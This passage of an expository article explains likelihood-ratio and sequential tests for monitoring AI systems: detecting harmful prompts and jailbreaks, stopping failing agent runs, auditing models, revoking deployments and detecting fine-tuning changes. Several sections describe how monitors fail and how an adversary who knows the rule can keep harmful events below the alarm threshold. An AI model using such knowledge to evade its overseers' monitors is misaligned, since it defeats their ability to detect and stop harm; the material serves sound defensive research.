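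They also trained a classifier to distinguish normal inputs from corrupted ones. At telling clothing from digits, its area under the curve was only 0.455, while the ratio of two density models reached 0.973 with the same kind of corruption. With unlimited data, the classifier's logit should recover essentially the same ratio. It fell short probably because digits resemble neither of its training sets, so training did not determine its output for them.

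Other proposals correct for the complexity of each image, or penalise disagreement among several models. The second approach failed in Ren and colleagues' experiment on clothing and digits, where penalising disagreement among five models raised the area only to 0.221. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) observes that nearly all such proposals still reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers, and suggests keeping the responses from every part of the model instead.

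A better density model isn't necessarily a better detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) fitted normal distributions to the features that a neural network extracts from photographs, then deliberately made the fit worse by moving the covariance towards that of independent features with equal variances. Detection improved steadily as the fit got worse. The density is only half of the likelihood ratio, so an error in $p_0$ can happen to compensate for the wrong choice of $p_1$.

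### Language models as the alternative

Text is discrete, so its probabilities don't change with the coordinates. Flagging improbable text still implies a uniform alternative, but the uniform distribution is now over all strings of characters, nearly all of which are gibberish. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, propose a better alternative. Developers often take a pretrained language model and train it further on text from one domain, such as legal documents. Zhang and colleagues use the further-trained model as $p_0$ and the original model as $p_1$, so the alternative is ordinary human language. These are their areas under the ROC curve with Llama-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters:

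| Normal text | Foreign text | Probability alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Requests to an assistant | Out-of-scope requests | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Enron emails | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The large reversal in the first row is due to text length. Newsgroup posts are much longer than the review sentences, and each additional word lowers a text's probability. The ratio largely removes this effect because both models score the same text. The second row is a fairer test because both kinds of request come from the same domain, and the improvement there is smaller.

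In the last row the ratio does worse than the probability alone. Zhang and colleagues explain that spammers misspell words to avoid filters, so their messages don't resemble ordinary language and the pretrained model is a poor $p_1$. When they trained the numerator on actual spam, the area rose to 1.000. The model of normal messages was the same in both cases, so this is the clearest evidence in their experiments that the quality of the alternative matters.

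Short questions were difficult too. For a model specialised in mathematics, the ratio for the question alone often ranked general-knowledge questions as more mathematical than mathematics problems, with an area of 0.21 on one collection. Letting the model answer and computing the ratio for its answer given the question raised the area to 0.74. For a model specialised in law, the ratio for the answer given the question had an area as low as 0.005, while the ratio for the answer alone had areas between 0.89 and 0.99. An operator couldn't have known which version to use without testing them on some foreign questions.

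### Novel is not the same as harmful

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) apply anomaly detection to AI safety. In *Trust The Typical*, they argue that developers should model safe prompts instead of trying to list every kind of harmful one. Their detector converts a prompt into three embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and measures where the prompt lies relative to its nearest neighbours in a collection of safe prompts. It flags prompts whose measurements are improbable for safe text. They trained it on about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones.

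On OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts, the better version of the detector had a false positive rate of 2.0% at 95% recall. The paper describes this as a 37-fold reduction over the best baseline, which had a rate of 75.2%. But the paper's results also include a commercial service, Perspective API, with a rate of 51.7%, and the reduction over that service is about 26-fold. On another collection, Civil Comments, Perspective API had a lower false positive rate than the new detector, 14.1% against 17.2%.

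Another, more basic problem with the comparison is that the safe examples were instructions written for AI assistants, while many of the harmful ones were social media posts, so a detector could do well by telling posts from instructions. Results were much weaker on some collections where the harmful examples were also requests to an assistant. On XSTest, the two versions of the detector had areas under the ROC curve of only 0.58 and 0.68. Ganguly and colleagues argue that attacks must deviate from typical language to work, which may be true of many jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), but people can also ask for something harmful in ordinary words.

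Even the choice of distance measure made a large difference. In a preliminary test on safe and toxic text, ordinary distance from the average safe embedding gave an area of 0.73, and a distance that accounts for the covariance of the safe embeddings gave 0.94. For photographs, removing the covariance had helped. Both distances rank points by their density under some normal distribution, and without a specified $p_1$ we can't tell from the safe data which one will work.

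Safe traffic also changes. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested an existing detector that models only benign inputs, adding benign inputs of a kind it hadn't seen. Its precision dropped sharply because it flagged many of them. The proposed replacement scores each input against both malicious and benign examples. The operator needs examples of attacks again, but a new kind of harmless request no longer counts as evidence of an attack just because it is new.

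## Deciding while the data are still arriving

A monitor watching an account or an AI agent usually receives data one message or one step at a time. An operator who waits for the complete record may act too late. After each observation, the operator can flag the account or agent, clear it, or keep watching.

Because LLRs add up, each new observation only adds a term to the running total. After $n$ observations that are independent under each hypothesis, the total is

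$$L_n=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p_1(x_i)}{p_0(x_i)}.$$

On average it rises by $D(p_1\,\|\,p_0)$ per observation if $H_1$ is true and falls by $D(p_0\,\|\,p_1)$ if $H_0$ is true.

In the running example each message moves the total by 2 nats on average, so a few messages are usually enough. For a weaker monitor, with benign scores from $N(0,1)$ and harmful ones from $N(0.5,1)$, the LLR of a score $x$ is $0.5x-0.125$. Its standard deviation is 0.5, and its mean is +0.125 for harmful messages and −0.125 for benign ones. After one message the total's standard deviation is four times the size of its mean, and the two become equal only after 16 messages.

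### How fast errors become rarer

Let $\beta_n$ be the lowest miss rate that any test of $n$ independent observations can achieve with a false positive rate of $\alpha$. *Stein's lemma* is that, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$-\frac1n\log\beta_n\;\to\;D(p_0\,\|\,p_1).$$

If $H_0$ is true, the total log-likelihood ratio after $n$ observations will be close to $-nD(p_0\,\|\,p_1)$, so a test with a fixed false positive rate must put its threshold near that value. Data with a total of $-\ell$ are $e^{-\ell}$ times as probable under $H_1$ as under $H_0$. The miss rate, the chance that a harmful account scores below the threshold, therefore falls roughly like $e^{-nD(p_0\|p_1)}$, whatever false positive rate the operator chose.

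An operator with fixed priors and costs uses a fixed threshold instead, and both error rates then fall at the same speed. Take a threshold of zero and any $s$ between 0 and 1. Since $e^{sL_n}$ is at least 1 whenever $L_n\ge 0$, the false positive rate is at most the average of $e^{sL_n}$ under $H_0$, which is

$$\left(\int p_0(x)^{1-s}\,p_1(x)^{s}\,dx\right)^{n}.$$

The same expression bounds the miss rate. Choosing the $s$ that minimizes the integral gives an error rate of at most $e^{-nC}$, where $C$ is minus the logarithm of the minimum. Herman Chernoff proved that no test improves on this exponent, and $C$ is now called the *Chernoff information*.

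The table gives the exponents in nats per observation. The last row uses the earlier example of a phrase that occurs in half of harmful messages and 1% of benign ones.

| Observation | Miss rate, FPR held fixed | FPR, miss rate held fixed | Both, threshold held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, $N(0,1)$ against $N(2,1)$ | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Score, $N(0,1)$ against $N(0.5,1)$ | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
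| Whether the phrase occurs | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.27 |

These exponents describe the limit of many observations and can mislead for short records. For nine messages in the running example, Stein's exponent gives an estimated miss rate of $e^{-18}$, or one in 66 million. With a false positive rate of 1%, the actual miss rate is about one in 8,000. It is higher because the threshold is 2.3 standard deviations above the benign average, which is still a large part of the distance between the two averages after nine messages.

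### Wald's test

Stein's lemma and the Chernoff exponent apply when $n$ is fixed in advance. In the *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, the data determine $n$. The test flags as soon as the total log-likelihood ratio reaches an upper boundary $a$, clears as soon as it reaches a lower boundary $-b$, and otherwise takes another observation.

The boundaries follow from the error rates alone. Every record that ends at the upper boundary is at least $e^a$ times as probable under $H_1$ as under $H_0$. Adding up all such records shows that the recall is at least $e^a$ times the false positive rate. The same argument applies to the lower boundary. Wald treated these inequalities as equalities, which gives

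$$a=\log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha},\qquad b=\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}$$

for a false positive rate of $\alpha$ and a miss rate of $\beta$. If both are 1%, the boundaries are at $\pm\log 99$, or about ±4.6 nats.

Wald also proved that the average final total equals the average number of observations times the average LLR of one observation. With the weak monitor, a harmful account's total ends near +4.6 with probability 99% and near −4.6 with probability 1%, so the average final total is 4.50. Dividing by 0.125, the average LLR of one message from a harmful account, gives an average of 36 messages. A test with a fixed sample size needs 87 messages for the same error rates.

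No procedure with these error rates can average fewer than 36 messages. The final decision is computed from the data, so its KL divergence can't exceed that of the data. A decision with 1% errors of each kind has a divergence of $0.99\log 99-0.01\log 99=4.50$ nats, and each message supplies 0.125, which gives a minimum average of $4.50/0.125=36$. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved the exact result for independent observations with the same distribution. Among all tests with error rates no higher than its own, Wald's test has the lowest average number of observations under both $H_0$ and $H_1$.

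The total usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it, which raises the real average from 36 to about 38 or 39 messages and lowers the error rates to about 0.75%. The number of messages needed also varies a lot, and roughly one account in 20 needs more than the 87 of the fixed test. If the true mean is 0.25, halfway between the two hypotheses, the total doesn't drift and the average is about 95 messages, more than the fixed test uses. The optimality theorem doesn't rule this out because it applies only when one of the two hypotheses is true.

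The same lower bound shows that distinguishing between similar event rates takes many trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) considers certifying a simulated robot system in which 45% of trials contain an undesirable event. A procedure that certifies such a system at least 95% of the time, but certifies a system with a 46% rate at most 0.6% of the time, needs about 22,900 trials on average, whereas the experiment allowed 40.

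Wald's test has been useful where observations are expensive or delay is harmful. In 2003 David Spiegelhalter and colleagues showed that a version adjusted for patients' risk could have identified Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered his patients, long before he was caught.

AI developers have a similar problem when they check whether an update has made an agent worse. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a 10-point fall in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. Each check of 50 scenarios with the most expensive models therefore costs \$25,000 to \$75,000. In tests on five models, Wald's method reduced the number of runs by 78%, although the paper elsewhere expects about 50%. The saving can be larger if the agent's success rate is far above or far below both of the rates being compared, because the total log-likelihood ratio then drifts faster.

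### An alarm that is valid at any time

An operator who monitors deployed systems may never want to clear an account permanently. The test then has no lower boundary, and the operator watches until there is an alarm, possibly for years. This gives a false alarm unlimited opportunities to occur, so we need to bound the probability that one ever does.

Let $M_n=e^{L_n}$ be the likelihood ratio of the first $n$ observations, with $M_0=1$. Each new observation multiplies this by its own ratio, which averages 1 under $H_0$ by Turing's theorem. So if $H_0$ is true, the expected value of $M_{n+1}$ given the first $n$ observations is $M_n$. A process with this property is called a *martingale*. The property also holds for dependent observations if each new ratio uses the densities of that observation given the earlier ones.

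Now suppose the operator raises an alarm the first time $M_n$ reaches $1/\alpha$. Stopping doesn't change the average of a martingale within any fixed number of observations, so the average of the stopped ratio is still at most 1. By the $1/k$ bound on misleading ratios, the probability of a false alarm by that time is at most $\alpha$, however large the number, and so

$$P_{H_0}\!\left(M_n\ge \tfrac1\alpha \text{ for some } n\right)\le\alpha.$$

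This is *Ville's inequality*.

For a 1% false alarm probability, the threshold is a ratio of 100, or 4.61 nats, which is almost the same as Wald's upper boundary. A harmful account still triggers an alarm after about 37 messages, but 99% of benign accounts never do, no matter how long they are monitored.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

The likelihood ratio is one example of an *e-process*, a non-negative running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time, under every distribution in $H_0$. Ville's inequality holds for all e-processes, so an operator can use any of them with the same $1/\alpha$ threshold.

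Statisticians often explain an e-process as the wealth of a gambler who bets against $H_0$. The gambler starts with one unit of money and picks a distribution $q$ for each observation $x$ before seeing it. The money is then multiplied by $q(x)/p_0(x)$. If $H_0$ is true, this multiplier averages 1, so the bets are fair and a large gain is evidence against $H_0$. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), for instance, builds an e-process by betting repeatedly against the hypothesis that a model's error rate is above a limit.

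The choice of $q$ affects how fast the money grows. If $H_1$ is true, the average growth in its logarithm per observation is

$$D(p_1\,\|\,p_0)-D(p_1\,\|\,q).$$

The second term is never negative and is zero when $q=p_1$, so the likelihood ratio grows fastest, a property called *log-optimality*. With the weak monitor, a gambler who correctly assumes a harmful mean of 0.5 gains 0.125 nats per message. One who assumes 0.25 gains 0.094, one who assumes 1 gains nothing, and one who assumes 2 loses a nat per message. Exaggerating the difference between the hypotheses is therefore worse than understating it.

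All four gamblers have valid tests, because the multiplier averages 1 under $H_0$ for any $q$ chosen before the observation arrives, including one learned from earlier data. An error in $p_1$ slows or prevents detection, but an error in $p_0$ can invalidate the $1/\alpha$ limit on false alarms.

### A change at an unknown moment

Wald's test assumes that an account is either harmful from the first message or never harmful. But criminals can take over an honest customer's account, and an update can damage a model that used to work. The running total is then slow to reflect the change. With the weak monitor, 1,000 benign messages bring the total down to about −125, so after a takeover it takes another 1,000 messages to get back to zero.

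The statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, the *cumulative sum* or CUSUM procedure. It resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

$$W_n=\max\big(0,\;W_{n-1}+\text{LLR}(x_n)\big).$$

The CUSUM statistic is the highest total that the sum of log-likelihood ratios could reach if it started at any point in the past. CUSUM is therefore a generalised likelihood ratio that estimates the time of the change from the data.

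Because of this fitting, $e^{W_n}$ isn't an e-process. Even if nothing ever changes, CUSUM will eventually produce a false alarm, so operators measure the average time between false alarms instead of the probability of one. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that, as false alarms become rarer, no other rule has a substantially shorter worst-case average delay.

Another method is to average over starting points, using weights that sum to one. An average of e-processes is also an e-process, so the $1/\alpha$ threshold applies again. If the weight on starting at message $j$ is $1/(j(j+1))$, a change at message 1,000 has a weight of about one in a million, so crossing the threshold takes 13.8 more nats of evidence. The table compares these methods for the weak monitor.

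| Method | Threshold (nats) | False alarms if nothing changes | Average delay after a change at message 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | 4.6 | 1% chance at most, ever | about 1,040 messages |
| CUSUM | 4.6 | every 1,400 messages on average | up to 34 |
| CUSUM | 11.2 | every million messages on average | up to 86 |
| Weighted average of starts | 4.6 | 1% chance at most, ever | up to about 150 |

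An operator who can tolerate an occasional false alarm and keep monitoring would probably prefer CUSUM. If an alarm shuts a system down permanently, the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm is more valuable.

### Learning the ratio for AI agents

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, apply sequential testing to AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. A separate model, the *verifier*, scores the work after each action. The question is whether to let the agent continue or to stop it because it is heading for a wrong answer. Here $H_0$ is that the run will succeed and $H_1$ that it will fail. (The paper numbers the two distributions the other way round.)

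Nobody knows the distribution of the verifier's scores under either hypothesis, so the method learns from past runs with known results. It trains a separate classifier for each step on all the scores up to that step, and divides the classifier's predicted odds by the prior odds to estimate the likelihood ratio. It then computes these ratios for a second set of runs and records the highest one that each successful run reached. The alarm threshold comes from these maxima, so its validity doesn't depend on how accurate the ratios are.

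With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration runs, the method flags at most a share $\alpha$ of future successful runs. This guarantee requires enough successful calibration runs to be confident that the largest recorded maximum is above the true cut-off. If $\alpha$ is 5%, each run's maximum has at most a 95% chance of falling below that cut-off, and the chance that all $n$ do is at most $0.95^n$. This first falls below 5% at $n=59$, so 95% confidence requires at least 59 successful runs. A 1% false alarm rate with the same confidence requires at least 299. With fewer runs than the minimum, the method never raises an alarm.

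The experiments used three agents and six collections of mathematics and general question-answering problems. The verifiers were weak, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.59 and 0.70. The next table gives results for one collection, HotpotQA, with a false alarm limit of 40%.

| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failing runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's stated probability below 40% | 60% | 84% |
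| Estimated ratio, threshold based on $1/\alpha$ | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

E-valuator had the highest recall of the methods that stayed within the false alarm limit. But the method in the last row had a false alarm rate less than a third of the limit, so the two error rates don't show how much better the learned ratio would be at equal false alarm rates. A limit of 40% is also far too high for most safety monitoring.

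Early stopping saved some computation. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the agent solved 57% when every run was allowed to finish. With E-valuator, it solved 49% and used 84% as many tokens, the units of text that a language model generates. The verifier-based methods needed more than 98% as many tokens as the full runs to reach a similar accuracy.

Calibrating the verifier's probabilities doesn't control false alarms, because the false alarm rate is measured among successful runs rather than flagged ones. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which 99% of runs have a 0.5% chance of success and the remaining 1% have a 50% chance. A verifier that reports these probabilities is perfectly calibrated, but flagging every run whose chance of success is below 1% stops about half of the runs that would have succeeded.

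### One threshold may be enough

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested whether the learned ratios are necessary. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time the verifier's safety score falls below a single threshold, chosen from calibration runs. They chose the threshold in two ways, one that limits the false alarm rate on average over possible calibration sets and one that limits it with high probability, and compared both with two versions of E-valuator.

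On MATH, the high-probability threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as the calibrated E-valuator. E-valuator caught more failures in conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers. But the single thresholds caught more in FineHarm, a set of single exchanges labeled for harmful text, and they raised alarms earlier in all these tests.

The comparison of delays has a weakness because each monitor's average includes only the failures it caught. If one monitor catches 50 failing runs, each 40% of the way through, and a second catches the same 50 at the same point and another 20 at 90%, their average delays are 40% and 54%. The second monitor looks slower even though it is never later on any run. This could explain part of the reported difference where E-valuator caught more failures, but not on FineHarm, where it caught fewer.

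Schirmer and colleagues also tested E-valuator with the theoretical threshold of $1/\alpha$ instead of a calibrated one. On solutions by Mistral-7B, a small language model that solved only 26% of the problems, this version exceeded its false alarm limits of 5% and 10%. Similarly, Sadhuka and colleagues' variant of the $1/\alpha$ rule exceeded its limit on four of the six collections.

Both results are consistent with Ville's inequality, which applies only to the true ratio or another e-process. E-valuator estimates the ratio at each step with a different classifier, so its successive values need not form a martingale. Even if every estimate averaged 1 under $H_0$, each could exceed 20 with probability 5%. If these errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten steps would be about 40%. Calibrating on the maximum of each run accounts for the repeated chances of a false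 alarm, so the calibrated version can control false alarms even with inaccurate ratios.

Log-optimality doesn't imply that a learned ratio must beat a single threshold on the raw verifier score. It compares the exact ratio with other e-processes, and a raw verifier score isn't an e-process. It also concerns the average growth of evidence, not recall within a short run at a given false alarm rate. When the developer has only a few hundred runs, and even fewer that last long enough to train the later classifiers, errors in estimating the ratio can cancel its advantage.

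How much the earlier scores help depends on the verifier. Each score already reflects everything the agent has done so far. If the latest score were sufficient for predicting failure, the best ratio would depend only on that score, though possibly in a different way at each step. Earlier scores add more when the verifier is weak. This may explain why a calibrated single threshold did badly in the first paper and well in the second, since the two papers used different agents and verifiers. In both studies, the developer could have compared the two methods on held-out runs before choosing one.

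In one of Schirmer and colleagues' tests, the verifier mattered more than the statistical method. They replaced the verifier's scores with Mistral's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to obtain. With a false alarm limit of about 30%, every method's recall fell from over 90% to about 50%.

Some operators would rather limit misses than false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues' method can do this by choosing the threshold from failing runs, and they write that E-valuator can't. Sadhuka and colleagues say one could swap its two hypotheses. Both seem partly right, because the swapped test limits how often a failing run passes as successful. But it accumulates evidence of success, so it doesn't by itself provide an early alarm for failure.

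### Audits with a known null hypothesis

The $1/\alpha$ threshold is easier to justify when $H_0$ is a stated limit on an error rate, because then no one has to estimate $p_0$. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses this threshold to search for groups of inputs on which a model performs badly. Its $H_0$ is that the model's accuracy is at least $g$ on every group that makes up 5% or more of inputs. The auditor chooses a group, draws a random input from it and checks the model's answer, then uses the result to choose the next group.

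In the simplest version, the auditor multiplies the likelihood ratios for accuracy $g-d$ against accuracy $g$, where $d$ is a fixed gap. With $g=83\%$ and $g-d=60\%$, each wrong answer adds 0.86 nats to the log of the product and each right answer subtracts 0.32. An alarm at the 5% level requires 3.0 nats, which takes about 18 answers on average for a group with 58% accuracy. For a group with 80% accuracy, which also violates $H_0$, the total drifts downwards and the test usually raises no alarm.

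More flexible versions estimate the accuracy from earlier answers and average over possible starting points, since the auditor may need time to find a bad group. Combining the two gave the highest power among the adaptive methods. The researchers also audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its agreement with human annotators ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and the automated auditor learned to sample the worst categories most often.

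An audit can miss a failing group, so Zhou and colleagues test a second hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy finds a failing group within a set budget of observations. Rejecting this hypothesis means that the model has passed this particular audit. The rejection supports a claim about all groups only if the strategy would eventually find any failing group that exists. In their simulations, models with real failures often passed audits that used weak strategies.

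The false alarm guarantee requires the auditor to choose each group and each bet before seeing the answer, and to sample at random within the group. An auditor who writes individual prompts that they expect the model to fail isn't sampling from a group that makes up 5% of inputs. A long run of failures then shows that the model has weaknesses, but not that its accuracy is low on any large group. The scoring must also be correct, or the test measures the scorer's errors as well as the model's.

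### Revoking a deployment

Singh uses the mixture ratio to decide when to shut a deployed system down. Each task either produces a harmful event or doesn't, and $H_0$ is that the probability of an event, given the history, never exceeds a reference rate $p_0$. For a deployment of at most $H$ tasks, the monitor averages over $H$ alternative rates $r_j$, spaced evenly between $p_0$ and 1. If $K_t$ of the first $t$ tasks have produced events, the ratio is

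$$M_t=\frac1H\sum_{j=1}^{H}\left(\frac{r_j}{p_0}\right)^{K_t}\left(\frac{1-r_j}{1-p_0}\right)^{t-K_t}.$$

The system stops permanently when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$. By Ville's inequality, this happens to a system that satisfies $H_0$ with probability at most $\alpha$.

The monitor also limits the damage from an adversary who knows the rule and can see $M_t$. If events are much more common than $p_0$, one of the alternatives is close to the observed rate. The ratio for that alternative is roughly $e^{2z^2/t}$ or more, where $z$ is the number of events above the expected $p_0t$. It has a weight of $1/H$, so $M_t$ stays below $1/\alpha$ only if $z$ is less than about $\sqrt{(t/2)\log(H/\alpha)}$. With corrections for the spacing of the alternatives and for the event that triggers the alarm, Singh proves that for $H\ge 8$ the excess can never be more than

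$$\sqrt{\frac H2\left(\log\frac H\alpha+\frac{1-p_0}{4p_0}\right)}+1.$$

For a reference rate of 10% and $\alpha=5\%$, the bound is 23 excess events in 100 tasks (23%) and 270 in 10,000 tasks (2.7%).

A monitor with a single alternative has no such guarantee. If it compares a rate of 50% with the reference rate of 10%, each event adds 1.61 nats and each task without an event subtracts 0.59. If an adversary causes events in 25% of tasks, two and a half times the reference rate, the total drifts downwards and the adversary can usually continue indefinitely.

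The mixture's guarantee requires trustworthy records of the outcomes and an operator who can stop the system permanently. It also measures the excess over the reference rate $p_0$, not over the system's normal event rate. If the normal rate is 2% and $p_0$ is 10%, an adversary can cause eight extra events per 100 tasks without exceeding $p_0$. The bound does not help if the first event is a catastrophe, because the monitor can react only after an event has occurred.

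## Ratios computed from language models' own probabilities

Most detection problems require estimating the two distributions or learning their ratio from examples. Text from a language model can be an exception, because the model computes an exact probability for everything it might write. If $H_0$ and $H_1$ are two models whose probabilities we can read, both are simple hypotheses, so the Neyman–Pearson lemma applies without approximation.

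### Which of two models wrote a text

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the prompt and the text so far, then draws the next token from this distribution. Let $p_0(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ be the probability that model A gives to token $x_t$ after the earlier tokens $x_{<t}$, and $p_1(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ the probability that model B gives it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these, so

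$$\text{LLR}(x)=\sum_{t}\log\frac{p_1(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p_0(x_t\mid x_{<t})}.$$

The tokens don't have to be independent, because the probabilities in each token's ratio are conditioned on everything before that token. If the prompt is the same under both hypotheses, its probability cancels.

Suppose model B wrote the text, and the log ratio averages 0.05 nats per token. A typical token is then only about 5% more probable under B than under A, which is almost no evidence. But over 200 tokens the log ratio totals 10 nats on average, which is a likelihood ratio of about 22,000. When two models differ only slightly at each token, the variance of this total across texts is about twice its mean, as in the running example, so the standard deviation for 200 tokens is about 4.5 nats. At a false positive rate of 1%, the ratio test detects about 98% of B's 200-token texts but only 18% of its 20-token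 texts.

The detector must use the probabilities from which the text was sampled. Users often change the *temperature*, a setting that makes likely tokens even likelier when lowered. If the text was generated at a temperature of 0.5 and the detector computes probabilities at 1, the sum is no longer the LLR. If a person edited the text or a third model wrote it, neither hypothesis is true. A total of 10 nats still favours B over A, but it is not evidence against other authors.

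Developers also compute log-likelihood ratios when they train a model on human preferences. To keep the trained model $\pi$ close to the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, they usually subtract a penalty from its reward. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence $D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that $\pi$ generates. If the divergence is 10 nats per response, a single response from the trained model provides, on average, 10 nats of evidence that it came from $\pi$ rather than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

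Limiting this average only weakly limits how common a rare behaviour can become. Whether a response contains a certain behaviour depends only on the response, so the divergence between the two models' rates of that behaviour can't exceed the divergence between their distributions of responses. But a divergence of 10 nats would still allow a behaviour found in one in a million of the original model's responses to appear in about three-quarters of the trained model's responses.

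### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who can read a model's probabilities can measure a rare behaviour without waiting for it to appear in samples. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) uses this to check whether a provider has trained its model on private documents that the model was only supposed to consult. The auditor plants documents containing a trigger. A model trained on them should learn to produce a particular phrase when it sees the trigger again. The auditor then takes pairs of new documents, one with the trigger and one without, and computes the log-probability of the phrase at a fixed point in the model's answer to each. The test statistic is the difference within each pair, averaged over all pairs.

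Suppose the trigger raises the phrase's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. An auditor with access to the model's probabilities can read this difference directly, as 0.69 nats of log-probability. The lower bound that applies to Wald's test implies that an auditor who could only count how often the phrase appears would need more than 100,000 answers on average to distinguish the two rates with a 1% chance of each kind of error.

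*Diff Mining* (2026) doesn't require the auditor to know what to look for. It runs the original and the fine-tuned model on 1,000 web texts and, at every position, computes how much fine-tuning changed the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of each token in the vocabulary. It then averages each token's changes over all positions. Using log-probabilities instead would rank the tokens in the same order, because at any given position they differ from the logits by the same amount for every token. If a developer has fine-tuned a model on text about baking cakes, as in one of the paper's examples, tokens such as "cake" should rank high.

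This is a search for large log ratios rather than a likelihood ratio test, because neither model generated the web texts. An average over ordinary text can also miss a behaviour that appears only after an unusual prompt.

Fine-tuning can also suppress a failure without eliminating it. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes such failures common enough to study by moving along the line between the two models and beyond it. Let $p_M$ be the base model and $p_N$ the fine-tuned one. For the next token $u$ after text $h$, the method defines

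$$\log p_\alpha(u\mid h)=\log p_M(u\mid h)+\alpha\log\frac{p_M(u\mid h)}{p_N(u\mid h)}-\log Z_\alpha(h),$$

where $Z_\alpha$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting $\alpha=-1$ gives the fine-tuned model and $\alpha=0$ gives the base model. (Values in between give the same weighted products of two distributions that appear in Chernoff's bound.) Positive values undo the fine-tuning more than completely, so a suppressed failure should become more common than it was in the base model.

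Suppose the model must choose between a harmful token and a harmless one, and picks the harmful one with probability 1% before fine-tuning and 0.01% after. The log odds of the harmful token are −4.6 and −9.2. These log odds change linearly with $\alpha$, so at $\alpha=1$ they are about 0, and an auditor sees a failure in about half of samples instead of one in 10,000. Working back to the fine-tuned model's failure rate is harder for whole responses, because many token sequences can count as the same failure and their combined log odds need not change linearly with $\alpha$.

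The per-token differences also help in guessing whether a text was in a model's fine-tuning data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. It sums the increases in log-probability at those positions to get $P$ and the decreases to get $N$, then uses $P/N$ as its score. The LLR over the same positions is $P-N$, which can rank texts differently. For example, a text with $P=3$ and $N=1$ has a higher $P/N$ than one with $P=20$ and $N=10$ (3 against 2), but a lower $P-N$ (2 against 10). The Neyman–Pearson lemma doesn't imply that $P-N$ is the better score here, because the two models' probabilities give the LLR only for which of them wrote the text, not for whether the developer trained on it.

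### Detecting a changed model behind an API

Customers usually reach a model through an API, which returns its answers but often hides its probabilities. A provider can replace or compress the model without telling them, and bugs can also affect its answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, mention bugs at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks in 2025 and affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak.

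In their test, $H_0$ is that the model's parameters are the same as when the customer first sampled it, and $H_1$ is that they have changed. The customer sends the same prompt $n$ times and records only the first token of each answer. If $N_j$ answers begin with token $j$, the LLR is

$$\sum_j N_j\log\frac{p_{1,j}}{p_{0,j}}.$$

The customer knows neither distribution, so the theory mainly helps in choosing prompts. Chauvin and colleagues study changes that shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, since a fixed change would become trivially easy to detect as $n$ grew. The LLR then approaches a normal distribution with some variance $v$, and with mean $v/2$ if the model has changed or $-v/2$ if it hasn't. Our running example has $v=4$. The larger $v$ is, the fewer changes the best test misses. For a small change that moves the logit of token $j$ by $\delta_j$, their formula amounts to

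$$v\approx\frac{n\,\mathrm{Var}(\delta)}{\tau^2},$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature and the variance weights each token by its original probability.

Lowering the temperature therefore has opposite effects on different prompts. If one token is ahead, nearly all the probability moves to it, the variance vanishes faster than $\tau^2$, and the change becomes undetectable. If two tokens are tied for the lead, the variance stays positive and $v$ grows without limit. Suppose an update raises the logit of one of two tied tokens by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, but at a temperature of 0.001 it rises to 99.995%. If that token's logit had been ahead by 1 before the update, the low-temperature model would have picked it essentially every time before and after.

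Chauvin and colleagues call prompts with such ties *border inputs*. Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but they are common in practice, probably because computers round numbers and servers don't always repeat a calculation identically. To find border inputs, the customer sends random short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get different answers. The customer then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference. For every later check, the customer sends each of these five prompts three times and gets 15 one-token answers in total.

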